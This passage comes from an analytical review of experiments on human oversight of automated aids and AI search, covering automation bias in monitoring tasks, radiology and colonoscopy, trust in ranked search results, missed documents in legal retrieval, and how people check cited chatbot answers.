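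Even so, the aid raised the total score. Skitka gives average scores for all 100 events and for the 88 on which the aid was right. Subtracting the second from the first gives the scores for the 12 on which it was wrong.

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 on which the aid was wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
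| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid led its users to give about 11 correct responses they would otherwise have missed, and to miss about six they would otherwise have given. If people behaved the same way with a less accurate aid, it would do more harm than good once it was wrong on about 20% of events, though they might well watch it more closely.

The same figures are less encouraging as a test of oversight. The aid was right on 88 of every 100 events, so it would have scored 88 acting alone. With a person in charge, the score was 88.7. The students corrected nearly six of the aid's 12 errors but failed to respond correctly to five of the 88 events it got right. Most of those five failures were probably slips or slow responses, not decisions to overrule the aid, but they cancelled almost all the gain from the corrections. By the standard that human involvement must correct more errors than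 it introduces, this oversight was only just meaningful.

Too much faith in the aid does not explain the errors, because the students thought, on average, that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Believing that it missed almost one event in five gave them good reason to look at the gauges. They may still have been making a sensible trade-off, since they had little to lose and each glance took attention away from the joystick, but any attention they saved by relying on the aid did not noticeably improve their steering. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds.

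Organizations often respond to such results by adding another person. Skitka's second experiment, published in 2000, tested this with 144 students in 48 crews of one and 48 crews of two. In the larger crews, both members had to watch for events, while the co-pilot also worked through multiplication problems. The crews made an average of 1.85 omission errors out of six, or 31%, and a second member made no significant difference. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, they would both miss the same event less than 10% of the time. The crew members' misses were apparently not independent, or each member watched less because the other was there. Skitka cites earlier research on "social loafing", in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors on a vigilance task as people working alone.

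The experiment also compared ways to reduce errors. Skitka told some students that they could verify the aid's recommendations, told others that they must, and taught a third group about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" beside each recommendation. Neither the instruction to verify nor the prompt had a significant effect. Teaching students about the errors reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but made no significant difference to omission errors. This is plausible, because people can verify a recommendation but have no cue to look for an event that the aid has not announced. Each combination of conditions had only about eight crews, so a modest benefit from a second person or a prompt could easily have gone undetected.

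In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argue that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. A student who misses an unannounced gauge and one who obeys a false announcement make different errors, but both may have failed to take in what the gauge showed. This explanation fits the finding that people monitored well when they had nothing else to do. It also predicts that knowing more about a machine will not help a person much if her attention remains elsewhere.

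*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* claims that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. It also claims that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which is hard to reconcile with Skitka's results unless "prevent" means "eliminate". Her training reduced commission errors by about a third, but the trained students still followed 43% of the wrong recommendations.

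Attention may not be the whole explanation either. Alberdi and colleagues, who studied computer support in health care, argue that the term "over-reliance" hides several causes of error. Treating them all as a lack of care leads people to choose remedies, such as training, that do not address every cause. For example, a person might look at a gauge but trust the computer instead, and telling her to look again would not help.

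### Doctors with wrong suggestions

Most of Skitka's participants were students earning course credit, so trained professionals might do better. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. The radiologists assigned each mammogram to a category in BI-RADS, a standard system that helps doctors decide what to do next, and saw a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

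The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for 80% of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For moderately experienced radiologists, the figures were 81% and 25%. For the most experienced, who had been practising for more than 15 years on average, they were 82% and 46%, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. The most experienced were roughly twice as likely as the others to resist a wrong suggestion, but even they chose the wrong category for more than half of those mammograms.

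These figures probably overstate what would happen in a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the AI system was simulated, so the experiment measures how doctors respond to advice presented as a machine's, not how they work with a real product. The comparison is also between mammograms with right and wrong suggestions, so it does not show how the radiologists would have classified the same 12 mammograms alone, and some of those might have been difficult anyway.

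AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a smaller experiment that supplies that baseline, a 2026 pilot study by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues. Ten readers interpreted mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The final analysis covered 60 cases. On the 14 in which the tool had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it.

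False alarms had no such effect. On the 14 cases in which the tool had marked something harmless, readers were correct more often with it than without it (39% compared with 21%), possibly because many of its marks had low scores, which may have reassured readers about areas that had worried them. These results are the reverse of Skitka's, in which wrong recommendations misled people more often than missing ones. A radiologist can examine a marked area and dismiss it, but nothing draws her attention to an area the tool failed to mark. If the same holds for AI search, missed sources would be more dangerous than bad ones.

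The study also used cameras to track the readers' eyes. When the tool had missed a cancer, readers fixed their gaze slightly less often than when they worked unaided (0.44 times a second compared with 0.47) and for slightly less time. That fits the attentional account, but the change is very small compared with the fall in sensitivity. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it. The study cannot show whether reduced attention explains the fall, because it had only ten readers and all of them did the unaided round first.

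Other experiments suggest that expertise sometimes fully protects people against AI errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI reported false findings, the share rated as unremarkable fell from 63% without AI to 23% with it among inexperienced readers, and from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers. It stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, found a similar pattern. Misleading AI output nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage trainees on malignant cases, but the accuracy of those who had completed a rotation in breast imaging did not change.

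Automation bias therefore affects experts in some tasks and not others. Skill in the specific judgment required seems to protect people, as the breast imaging rotation suggests. For AI search, this would mean knowledge of the subject, such as Evans's knowledge of smartphone statistics, and general experience with AI tools may not help.

### Detection after routine use of AI

If skill protects people from a machine's errors, it matters whether using the machine erodes that skill. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible growths on the screen as the camera moves. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that may turn into cancer).

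*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI before and after the centres began using it routinely. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers told The Hospitalist that all of the doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

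The result is consistent with doctors having lost some skill, but an observational comparison cannot prove it. The two periods involved different patients, and patients vary greatly in how likely they are to have adenomas. HMP Global Learning Network reports that, in the study, the odds of finding one were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over as in younger patients. If doctors found adenomas in 15% of younger patients, this odds ratio would imply a rate of about 39% in older ones. If the share of older patients then fell from 56% to 31%, the overall rate would drop from 28.4% to 22.4% with no change in skill.

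Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found 31% lower odds of detection after exposure to AI, so age itself does not explain the decline. But a statistical model can adjust only for recorded differences. The centres might also have become busier, or their patients might have come for different reasons. In comments collected in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline. The fall was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates. This could be partly chance, since a centre tends to slip back after an unusually good period, though that alone would not lower the average across all centres.

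Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Doctors used to seeing marks on the screen might look less carefully without them, and a reminder could then restore their performance within a day. Budzyń and colleagues themselves wrote of a negative effect on doctors' "behaviour". To show a loss of skill, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for some months, then test both groups without it. If the AI group still did worse when the doctors knew their performance was being measured, lack of effort would be a less likely explanation.

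*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) points the other way. It found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later examinations than doctors who had trained conventionally. The study had only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could account for the difference. AI may also help beginners learn what an adenoma looks like and later make experienced doctors less attentive. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a Norwegian trial, describes evidence on the long-term effect as scarce. Bainbridge's worry that operators lose the skills they need for supervision is therefore still plausible for AI search, but the colonoscopy evidence supports it only modestly.

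### From gauges to sources

Skitka's students could check the aid by glancing at an instrument that was never wrong, but still missed 41% of the unannounced events. The user of a deep research agent has to open a page, find the relevant passage and decide whether it supports the report. If people skip a check that takes a second, they will probably skip many that take several minutes. However, the user has more time than the ten seconds that a gauge stayed in the red zone, and can give the report her full attention, which was enough to make monitoring very efficient in the 1993 experiment.

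AI reports may affect people in a way that a gauge warning does not, because they give explanations in confident prose rather than a bare instruction. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent language makes automation bias more likely, but notes that none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

A more basic difference is that every one of these tasks had a correct answer that the researchers knew, so they could count misses and false alarms. A gauge was either in the red zone or not, and three years of follow-up could confirm that a mammogram was normal. Some checks of an AI report also have a definite answer. For example, any careful reader can determine whether Statcounter's page gives 69% for Japan. The experiments are a fairly good guide to how people will perform on such checks.

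These experiments are a much poorer guide to how people judge sources. Whether web traffic is an acceptable measure of smartphone ownership depends on the purpose of the report, and two competent analysts might disagree. An experimenter would have to decide whose judgment counts before saying that a user had "missed" a weak source. Users also seldom learn whether they judged a source well, so they have little opportunity to improve.

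The experiments resemble the problem of missed sources even less. The unannounced gauge was on the student's screen, and the cancer that the tool overlooked was in the radiologist's image. Both could have found the problem by looking more closely at what was in front of them, but looking more closely at a report does not help a reader find a source it leaves out.

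## Experiments on trust in ranked search results

Search engines chose sources for people long before AI systems wrote answers from them. A search page ranks its links, and users who don't scroll down never see the ones near the bottom. Experiments on search engines show how much people rely on a machine's selection instead of making their own, and whether they can tell when it has left something out.

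### Clicks on altered Google results

*In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) tested whether people choose a search result for its content or for its position. At Cornell University, 22 students used Google to answer ten questions, such as who discovered the first modern antibiotic, while a camera tracked their eyes. One group saw the results in Google's own order. Software swapped the first two results for another group and reversed the whole page of about ten results for a third. *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) apparently describes the same experiment and reports that none of the students suspected any manipulation.

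Separate judges compared how promising the results looked, based on their titles and extracts. The table combines the clicks that Joachims and colleagues counted in the normal and swapped groups. It includes only the pages on which a student clicked just one of the top two results.

| Judges' view of the top two results | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second | Share choosing the first |
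|---|---|---|---|
| First more relevant | 34 | 2 | 94% |
| Equally relevant | 20 | 4 | 83% |
| Second more relevant | 15 | 9 | 63% |

Students chose the better result 94% of the time when it was listed first and 38% of the time when it was listed second, so they were not choosing on relevance alone. These percentages come from a small number of choices by a few students. The judges also disagreed about roughly one comparison in six, so some of the "worse" choices may have been reasonable. Many students never compared the two results. In an earlier phase with unaltered results, students who clicked the first link had looked at the second beforehand only 57% of the time.

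Reversing the order of the results made the students more careful. They spent an average of 10.9 seconds looking at the extracts, compared with 6.5 seconds for the normal order, according to the Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell U Study Reveals Students Trust in Google* (2007). The average position of the links they clicked moved down from 2.66 to 4.03. If students had ignored position and clicked the same pages in a reversed list of ten, the average would have been about 8.3, so the clicks moved only about a quarter of that distance. Pan and colleagues found that, despite the extra care, these students were less successful than those who saw the normal order.

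In a 2016 German replication, *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski gave 25 students similar tasks, and the findings were more favourable. When the results were shown in reverse order, about half of the first clicks went to the bottom result, which Google had ranked first. Position had more influence than relevance on where the students looked, but relevance had much more influence on what they clicked. Position still affected clicks, since pages that nobody clicked in places six to ten got some clicks when they were moved to the top.

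Most of these students were studying library science or related subjects, so they probably searched better than average. They also rated the relevance of each result themselves after finishing the task, and may have given higher ratings to results they had already clicked. Schultheiß and colleagues consider having participants rate the results an advantage, but this makes the two experiments hard to compare. The difference between their findings is therefore weak evidence that people have become more discerning.

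### Rankings and undecided voters

Epstein and Robertson (2015), in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact*, asked whether the order of search results can change political preferences. They ran five randomized experiments with a total of 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants researched the candidates on a mock search engine and stated their preferences before and after. Everyone could open the same pages, but the top results favoured one candidate for some participants and the opponent for others.

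Biased rankings increased the number of people who supported the favoured candidate by 20% or more. This percentage is relative to her initial support, so if 50 out of 100 voters preferred her before the search and 60 did afterwards, the increase would be 20%, although only ten voters had changed sides.

Few people noticed the bias. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, a later paper from Epstein's group, gives the figure as 8.6% in the experiment with more than 2,000 Americans. Those who noticed shifted even further towards the favoured candidate than those who did not. This does not prove that awareness is useless or harmful, because the researchers did not randomly assign who would notice. People who read more of the pages may have been more likely both to notice the bias and to be swayed by it. In other versions, Epstein and Robertson disguised the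 bias so well that participants showed no awareness of it.

The ranking could have swayed voters even if they didn't treat it as a verdict on the candidates. Someone who reads five favourable pages about a candidate and one critical page has some reason to think better of that candidate. Her mistake is to treat the six pages as a fair sample. Similarly, a person overseeing an AI's search can evaluate every page sensibly and still reach a conclusion that the ranking has largely determined.

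The artificial setting limits what the experiments imply about elections. The American participants chose between candidates in an Australian election, whom most of them presumably knew little about, and the mock search engine was their only source, whereas real voters also hear from friends, parties and the news. The Indian experiment took place during a real national election, which partly answers this objection, but it also measured stated preferences straight after a search. The experiments don't show how long the effect lasts or how many votes it would change.

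The largest reported shifts deserve particular caution. Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, notes that Epstein has told journalists of shifts as high as 80% in some demographic groups. If researchers compare many small groups, chance will make the largest shift look bigger than it is. The basic effect is better supported. Epstein and Robertson found it again in *A Replication of the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2016), and the later paper from Epstein's group cites 15 works as partial or full replications. Replications by the original team are weaker evidence than independent ones because they may share the original study's materials and assumptions.

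### Searching to check false news

A reader who doubts an AI report might run her own search. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity*, tested this kind of check on recent news articles in five experiments. In one experiment with 3,006 people, those encouraged to search online were 19% more likely to rate false claims as true, according to Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it*. If 30 of 100 people would believe a false story without searching, a 19% increase would make that about 36. The other four experiments gave consistent results.

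To find out why, the researchers used a browser extension to record what participants saw. The increase was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality information. This is plausible because few reliable outlets may have covered a new false story yet, and a query that repeats the headline's wording will tend to find sites that repeat the story. The searcher then sees several pages that agree and may take them for independent confirmation.

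However, the researchers randomized who was encouraged to search, not the quality of the results. People who received poor results may have written different queries or already been more inclined to believe the story. The explanation therefore has less support than the main finding that searching raised belief.

Searching also increased belief in true stories from low-quality sources, while Aslett and colleagues found inconsistent evidence of an increase for true stories from mainstream sources. By the standard of meaningful oversight, these checks did some good and some harm, and the balance depends on how many of the stories people check are false. The finding does not mean that people should stop checking, because the value of a second search depends on what it returns. A regulator's original survey is much better evidence than five copies of the same rumour, but someone who searches because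 she does not know the subject may be unable to tell the difference.

### How much two lawyers missed

In all these experiments, people judged results that they could see. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, studied whether people can judge how much a search has missed. The collection contained just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages, for the defence in a large corporate lawsuit. Blair (1996), in *STAIRS Redux*, identifies the lawsuit as a $237 million dispute over the construction of San Francisco's BART rail system. IBM's STAIRS software searched the full text for any words or combinations of words the user specified.

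The two principal defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals, who knew both the case and the software, turned these into queries and sent the lawyers copies of what they found. The lawyers marked each document as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant. They could ask for as many more searches as they wanted, and a search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that he or she was satisfied. The lawyers had set their own standard of finding at least 75% of the relevant documents.

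Blair and Maron then estimated the true recall for 40 of the requests. They sampled groups of documents that had narrowly failed to match the query, because usually less than 2% of the collection was relevant to a given request and a random sample of the whole would have contained almost nothing useful. If a query required four terms, for example, one group might contain the documents with the first three terms but not the fourth. They also added synonyms. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that their own searches had failed to find the documents. If a sample of 100 from a group of 1,000 contained five relevant documents, the estimate for the whole group would be about 50.

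Recall averaged 20% and ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. Only one of the 40 searches reached the 75% that the lawyers thought they had achieved. Even these figures are upper limits, since relevant documents outside the sampled groups did not count as missed.

On average, 79% of the documents the lawyers received were relevant. Suppose a search returned 38 documents, 30 of them relevant. A lawyer who believed she had found 75% of the relevant documents would think about 40 existed. At 20% recall there would be 150, and she would have missed 120 of them.

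This is the clearest demonstration that searchers cannot tell what is missing, because it rules out several other explanations. The lawyers knew the case well, having worked on it from the beginning. They were also good judges of relevance. Their judgments were almost perfectly consistent when Blair and Maron sent them the same documents more than once, and they recognized the missed documents as relevant once they saw them. No machine decided when to stop the search. In a further test, the lawyers ran five of the searches themselves, with an average recall of 15.2%, compared with 10.7% for the paralegals, but the difference was not statistically significant.

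Blair attributes their confidence to what the information scientist Don Swanson called the "fallacy of abundance" in 1960. A searcher who easily finds plenty of useful material concludes that little is left to find.

The missing documents could also come mostly from one side. In one request about an accident, the query used the word "accident". People who criticized what had happened used that word too, but those who were involved and perhaps to blame tended to write of an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty", so the search would have favoured the critics' account. In another case, Blair and Maron traced one device through five names and stopped after more than 40 hours of searching only because they had run out of time.

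The 20% figure is a poor guide to the recall of AI search because the study is so old. STAIRS matched exact words, so even a misspelling could make it miss a document, whereas a current search agent can try many synonyms in seconds and would probably find the phrase "unfortunate situation". The study also covers only one collection, one program and two lawyers. Blair later revealed that the lawsuit had been settled shortly before the test, so the lawyers may have been less determined than in a live case. The recall calculation also included marginally relevant documents, which a lawyer might not mind missing.

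None of these limits makes it easier to see what is missing. The computer scientist Gerard Salton, a prominent critic of the study's conclusions, argued that the system performed as well as working systems typically did, and even rather well. This is a defense of the software, but it makes the lawyers' belief look worse, because they would have been just as wrong with most other systems of the time. The user of an AI search has even less information than the lawyers, who knew which queries had produced their documents.

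### Blind deference or learned expectation

People who click a weak result at the top of a page may be deferring blindly to the ranking, whatever it contains. Or they may have learned from thousands of searches that the top results are usually good, so starting there saves time. A paper included in *America's Digital Shield*, Epstein's (2023) testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, gives a version of the second explanation, describing a daily regimen of "operant conditioning", or learning through reward. Every search that finds a good answer at the top reinforces the habit of clicking there.

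The experiments with altered Google results are the best evidence for telling the two apart, and they show that blind deference in its strict form is wrong. If people deferred blindly, they would keep clicking at the top when the ranking got worse. The Cornell students instead looked for longer and clicked lower down, and they chose the first result less often when the second was better. Half of the German students' first clicks were at the bottom of the list.

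A learned expectation explains both the adjustment and its limits. If years of experience have taught someone that the first result is usually best, a few odd pages should weaken that belief without destroying it. It would also explain why students chose the first of two equally relevant results 83% of the time, since position is a reasonable way to break a tie. Glick et al. analysed how rank affects clicks and likewise concluded that a high rank helps a website mainly through the search engine's reputation, and only partly by affecting what people notice. But partial deference to the search engine would produce much the same behaviour in a short experiment. A better test would be to give people a consistently poor ranking for several weeks, let them discover which results had misled them, and see whether they stopped favouring the top results.

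The voting experiments cannot settle the question, because either habit would lead people to read the top pages first. The false-news experiments fit a learned expectation somewhat better, because the harm occurred mostly where the results were poor. This would happen if people applied a habit that usually works to searches where it doesn't.

If the expectation is learned, experience can correct it, but only for mistakes that people discover. People notice at once when they open a useless page, but they may never learn that a search missed four-fifths of the relevant documents. The lawyers in Blair and Maron's study were astonished by their true recall, which they learned only because the study measured it, at a cost of almost half a million dollars.

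## Experiments on AI answers that cite sources

A page of search results leaves users to work out the answer, while an AI answer gives them a conclusion and links for checking it. Whether this makes oversight easier depends on how many people open the links, what the others do instead, and how the citations affect those who never click.

### Earlier comparisons of AI answers and search engines

The earlier experiments mostly gave some people an AI system and others a search engine. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reviews several of them. In one, Spatharioti and colleagues asked people to research consumer products. Those who used AI search needed fewer queries and were more satisfied, but they tended to accept the first answer, even on difficult tasks where accuracy was low.

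Si and colleagues (2024) had people judge factual claims using either ChatGPT's explanations or passages from Wikipedia. The people who read ChatGPT's explanations were faster than those who read Wikipedia and about as accurate overall, but their accuracy fell when the explanation was wrong. The overall comparison therefore depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. For example, if nine in ten explanations are right, a small gain in accuracy on those nine can offset a large loss on the tenth.

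Kim and colleagues (2024) studied how people respond when an AI system expresses uncertainty about its answers to medical questions. All participants could consult other sources, but those with access to the AI did so significantly less often than those without it, and they answered less accurately. Searching the web reduced blind agreement with the AI and improved accuracy, but not enough to match the group without AI. Kim and colleagues relied on participants' own reports of whether they had consulted other sources, which may be unreliable.

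In another experiment that Yazan and colleagues describe, people completed 24 tasks with Microsoft's Bing Chat and its ordinary search engine. They did equally well with both but felt more successful with the chatbot, which suggests that feeling successful is a poor reason to stop checking.

Many of these experiments let each person use only one tool at a time, but most people can now read an AI answer and, if they doubt it, search the web in another tab.

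### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

Yazan and colleagues tested this by giving 199 participants both tools. Each participant answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which animals other than primates were the first to recognize themselves in a mirror. Each question appeared with an answer from a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with working links to its sources. Each participant saw three wrong answers among the six. For the mirror question, the right answer was bottlenose dolphins, which passed the test in 2001. The wrong one was Asian elephants, whose success in 2006 became better known. A button on the page opened Google's results for the question, and participants could use any other source they liked. A browser extension recorded the address of each page they visited.

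The chatbot's answers had a large effect on participants' answers. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of a correct final answer were almost eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. For an average participant and a typical question, the chance of a correct answer was roughly 70% when the chatbot was right and 25% when it was wrong, which is about what random guessing among the four options would give.

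Someone who accepted all six of the chatbot's answers would have scored 50%. By these estimates, the participants did no better, because they changed right answers to wrong ones about as often as they corrected wrong ones. Yet review should help most when a system is wrong this often. The estimates, which come from a model, show no benefit from review, but they are too rough to rule out a small one.

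However, the questions were unusually difficult. Yazan and colleagues looked for questions on which web pages conflict, and all three wrong options for each question came from misleading search results. Many people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer then chose another wrong one. Every participant had a chatbot, so the experiment cannot show how well people would have done without one.

At least one question had a debatable answer. It asked for the year in which a country first recognized internet access as a basic human right. The researchers marked 2009, for France, as correct, but they acknowledge that 2000 would be correct on another reading of the question, because Estonia established a legal basis for access that year. Participants did worst on this question, and some of them may have weighed the evidence sensibly but interpreted the wording differently.

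The sample may also have excluded the least careful users. Most people who began the survey left after the introduction, which the researchers attribute mainly to having to install the extension. The researchers also removed anyone who agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes. These people may have been careless survey-takers, but they may also have been clear cases of overreliance.

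Half of the participants saw a "warm" version of the chatbot, which gave the same answers with emojis, compliments and a friendly closing line. When the chatbot was wrong, an average participant accepted the neutral version's answer about 35% of the time and the warm version's about 53% of the time. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases overreliance. But the estimated effect was nearly as large when the chatbot was right, though in that case it narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth may simply make people more likely to agree with the chatbot, which would do harm only when the chatbot is wrong. The effect was not significant across all answers combined, so this part of the evidence is fairly weak.

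### People who always check and people who never do

The clearest result is that most participants checked either for every question or for none. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened at least one page outside AI tools for all six questions, 63 did so for none, and 54 did so for some. On any one question, about 55% of participants opened such a page. If everyone had decided independently on each question with that probability, only about six people would have checked for all six questions and about two would have checked for none.

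Checking therefore seems to be mainly a habit that people bring with them. In the researchers' model, differences between participants explained a great deal of the variation in checking, and differences between questions explained almost none. But when the researchers asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 described checking under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. That is about twice as many as the 54 whose visits to non-AI pages varied from question to question, although some of the others may have varied how often they questioned the chatbot or consulted another AI.

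Participants were about equally likely to open a non-AI page whether the chatbot's answer was right or wrong. Checking would still have improved results if they had done it more often for wrong answers. Their failure to do so isn't surprising, since the researchers had edited right and wrong answers to look alike. The wrong ones were therefore silent errors, with nothing on the page to show which answers needed checking. Participants were more likely to look outside AI tools when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but these suspicions evidently did not lead them to the errors in particular.

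Yazan and colleagues found that trust predicted checking more strongly than anything else they measured. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open other sources, AI or otherwise. They were more likely to message the experiment's own chatbot, so when they sought confirmation, they often asked the system that had given the answer. One participant wrote, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it."

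The researchers treat this trust as an attitude that people held beforehand, but they measured it after the task. Someone who checked six answers and found three wrong had good reason to report less trust at the end than someone who checked none. Some of the link between trust and not checking may therefore exist because checking lowered trust. The stable habits make it plausible that attitudes also mattered, but a questionnaire before the first question would have separated the two effects much better.

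Participants who were more familiar with AI terms such as "hallucination" and "token" were not significantly more likely to check the chatbot's answers, but they were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. They may have been better at judging what they read. If so, counting page visits would miss much of what makes a person a good overseer, since two people can open the same page and only one may notice that it answers a slightly different question.

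### Links that few people open

People who checked rarely used the chatbot's own citations. Of the roughly 2,000 visits participants made to non-AI pages, only about 20, or 1%, were to links the chatbot had supplied.

The people who searched were not necessarily careless. Opening a citation lets someone check whether the source supports the answer, while a new search lets them check whether other sources agree. For example, a linked article about elephants might support the claim that elephants were first, but only another source would mention the dolphins. The design also encouraged searching, because the button opened Google with the question already entered. Some participants may have read only the results page, which the researchers appear to count as a visit to a non-AI page.

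Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, found similar neglect of citations in commercial products. They asked people to use nine systems, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, and recorded how often they hovered over or clicked on a reference. Both rates were below 25% on every system. ChatGPT's references attracted the most interest, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Average satisfaction was mostly above four out of five, even for systems whose references the researchers had rated as less accurate.

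Only 12 people took part, all undergraduates. One student who clicked on everything could raise the average by about eight percentage points, so the percentages are weak evidence about users in general or about differences between the systems. Cursor movements are also an imperfect measure of attention, because a person can read a website's name without pointing at it. Counting clicks on references would also miss students who checked an answer by searching elsewhere, as most of the checkers in the larger experiment did.

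The low rates are still notable because the students' task was to study each answer and evaluate its accuracy. The researchers did not mention the references, so the students had to decide whether to use them. A student might have felt able to judge the answers to some questions, such as why leaves change colour in autumn, without a source. High satisfaction with few clicks suggests that a plausible answer was usually enough for the students, but it does not prove that they accepted wrong answers.

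### The effect of citations on trust

Citations can affect readers who never open them by making an answer look well supported. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested this with 4,927 American adults in the spring of 2024. Each participant rated nine answers collected from Google's AI search feature, on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. Some saw the answers with clickable references, and others saw the same text without them.

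References raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, a small effect equivalent to nine ratings in a hundred rising by one point. The effect was larger among people with less education. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), an experiment on the presence, number and relevance of citations, also found that including them significantly increased trust. It cautions that people who report more trust do not necessarily rely on an AI system more.

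For seven of the nine answers, Li and Aral also prepared a version in which one link was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Each participant in the group with references saw three of these. Trust was 0.02 points lower for answers with a bad link, a difference that chance could easily explain. People spent longer on the first answer they saw, but even for that answer a bad link made no significant difference to their trust.

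The most likely explanation is that few people tried the links, so few noticed the broken ones. Participants with references spent about six seconds longer on each page and made only about one extra click for every three pages. The test was also mild, because the researchers broke only one link in each answer. An answer with only dead links might have aroused more suspicion.

Li and Aral say that references induce trust even when they are "hallucinated, invalid or broken". Their experiment supports this claim about the links, but it provides less evidence about whether citations make people believe falsehoods. The researchers changed the links but not the text, so bad citations did not make the answer less accurate.

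One of the questions accidentally comes closer to testing belief in a false answer. When the researchers asked Google's system about government policies to fight inflation, it recommended higher public spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article on how governments fight deflation. The researchers left this answer unchanged. References significantly increased trust in it, although readers could have seen the mismatch by opening the article. The answer about vaccines also misreported its source, but references made no significant difference to trust in it. Citations clearly can make a wrong answer more credible, but two cases are too few to establish how often they do.

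Citations may therefore weaken oversight slightly when people treat them as evidence that someone has already checked the answer. They also make oversight possible for readers who open them. Without citations, these readers would have no direct way to discover that a source was misreported.

### Right answers that people rejected

Participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment rejected roughly 30% of the chatbot's right answers. Since half of the chatbot's answers were right, this underreliance lowered participants' overall accuracy by about 15 percentage points. The loss would be larger with a more reliable chatbot. If the same people behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, their final accuracy would be only about 65%. They would probably reject fewer answers from a better chatbot, but they received no feedback on their answers, so it is unclear how they would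 learn that it was better.

Several attitudes that made people less likely to accept wrong answers also made them more likely to reject right ones. The table compares how these attitudes, knowledge of AI and use of other sources were each associated with the accuracy of participants' final answers.

| Participant's attitude or behaviour | When the chatbot was right | When the chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|
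| More trust in chatbots | More accurate | Less accurate |
| More familiar with the topic | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Thought the question was harder for the chatbot | Less accurate | More accurate |
| Knew more about AI | No clear difference | More accurate |
| Visited more AI pages | More accurate | No clear difference |
| Visited more non-AI pages | No clear difference | No clear difference |

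Telling everyone to be more sceptical would therefore help some people and harm others. Knowledge of AI was the only characteristic in the table associated with better results on wrong answers without clearly worse results on right ones. People who felt familiar with a topic were more likely to accept the chatbot's answer whether it was right or wrong, perhaps because it resembled something they had heard. Many people have probably read about elephants and mirrors, for example, and a vague memory of this would make the wrong answer more convincing.

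When participants thought a question was too hard for the chatbot, they lost more accuracy by rejecting right answers than they gained by rejecting wrong ones. But they rated the difficulty after answering, so some may have called a question difficult to justify having rejected the chatbot's answer.

The people Yazan and colleagues count as underreliant include some who searched the web for every question and preferred its results to the chatbot's answers. This stretches the term, because a person who checks a right answer and then accepts it has lost only time, and checking everything is reasonable when a chatbot is wrong half the time. The mistake is rejecting a right answer after checking it. Always preferring web pages could lead to that mistake, since pages can also be wrong and, as the experiments on false news found, searching can strengthen false beliefs.

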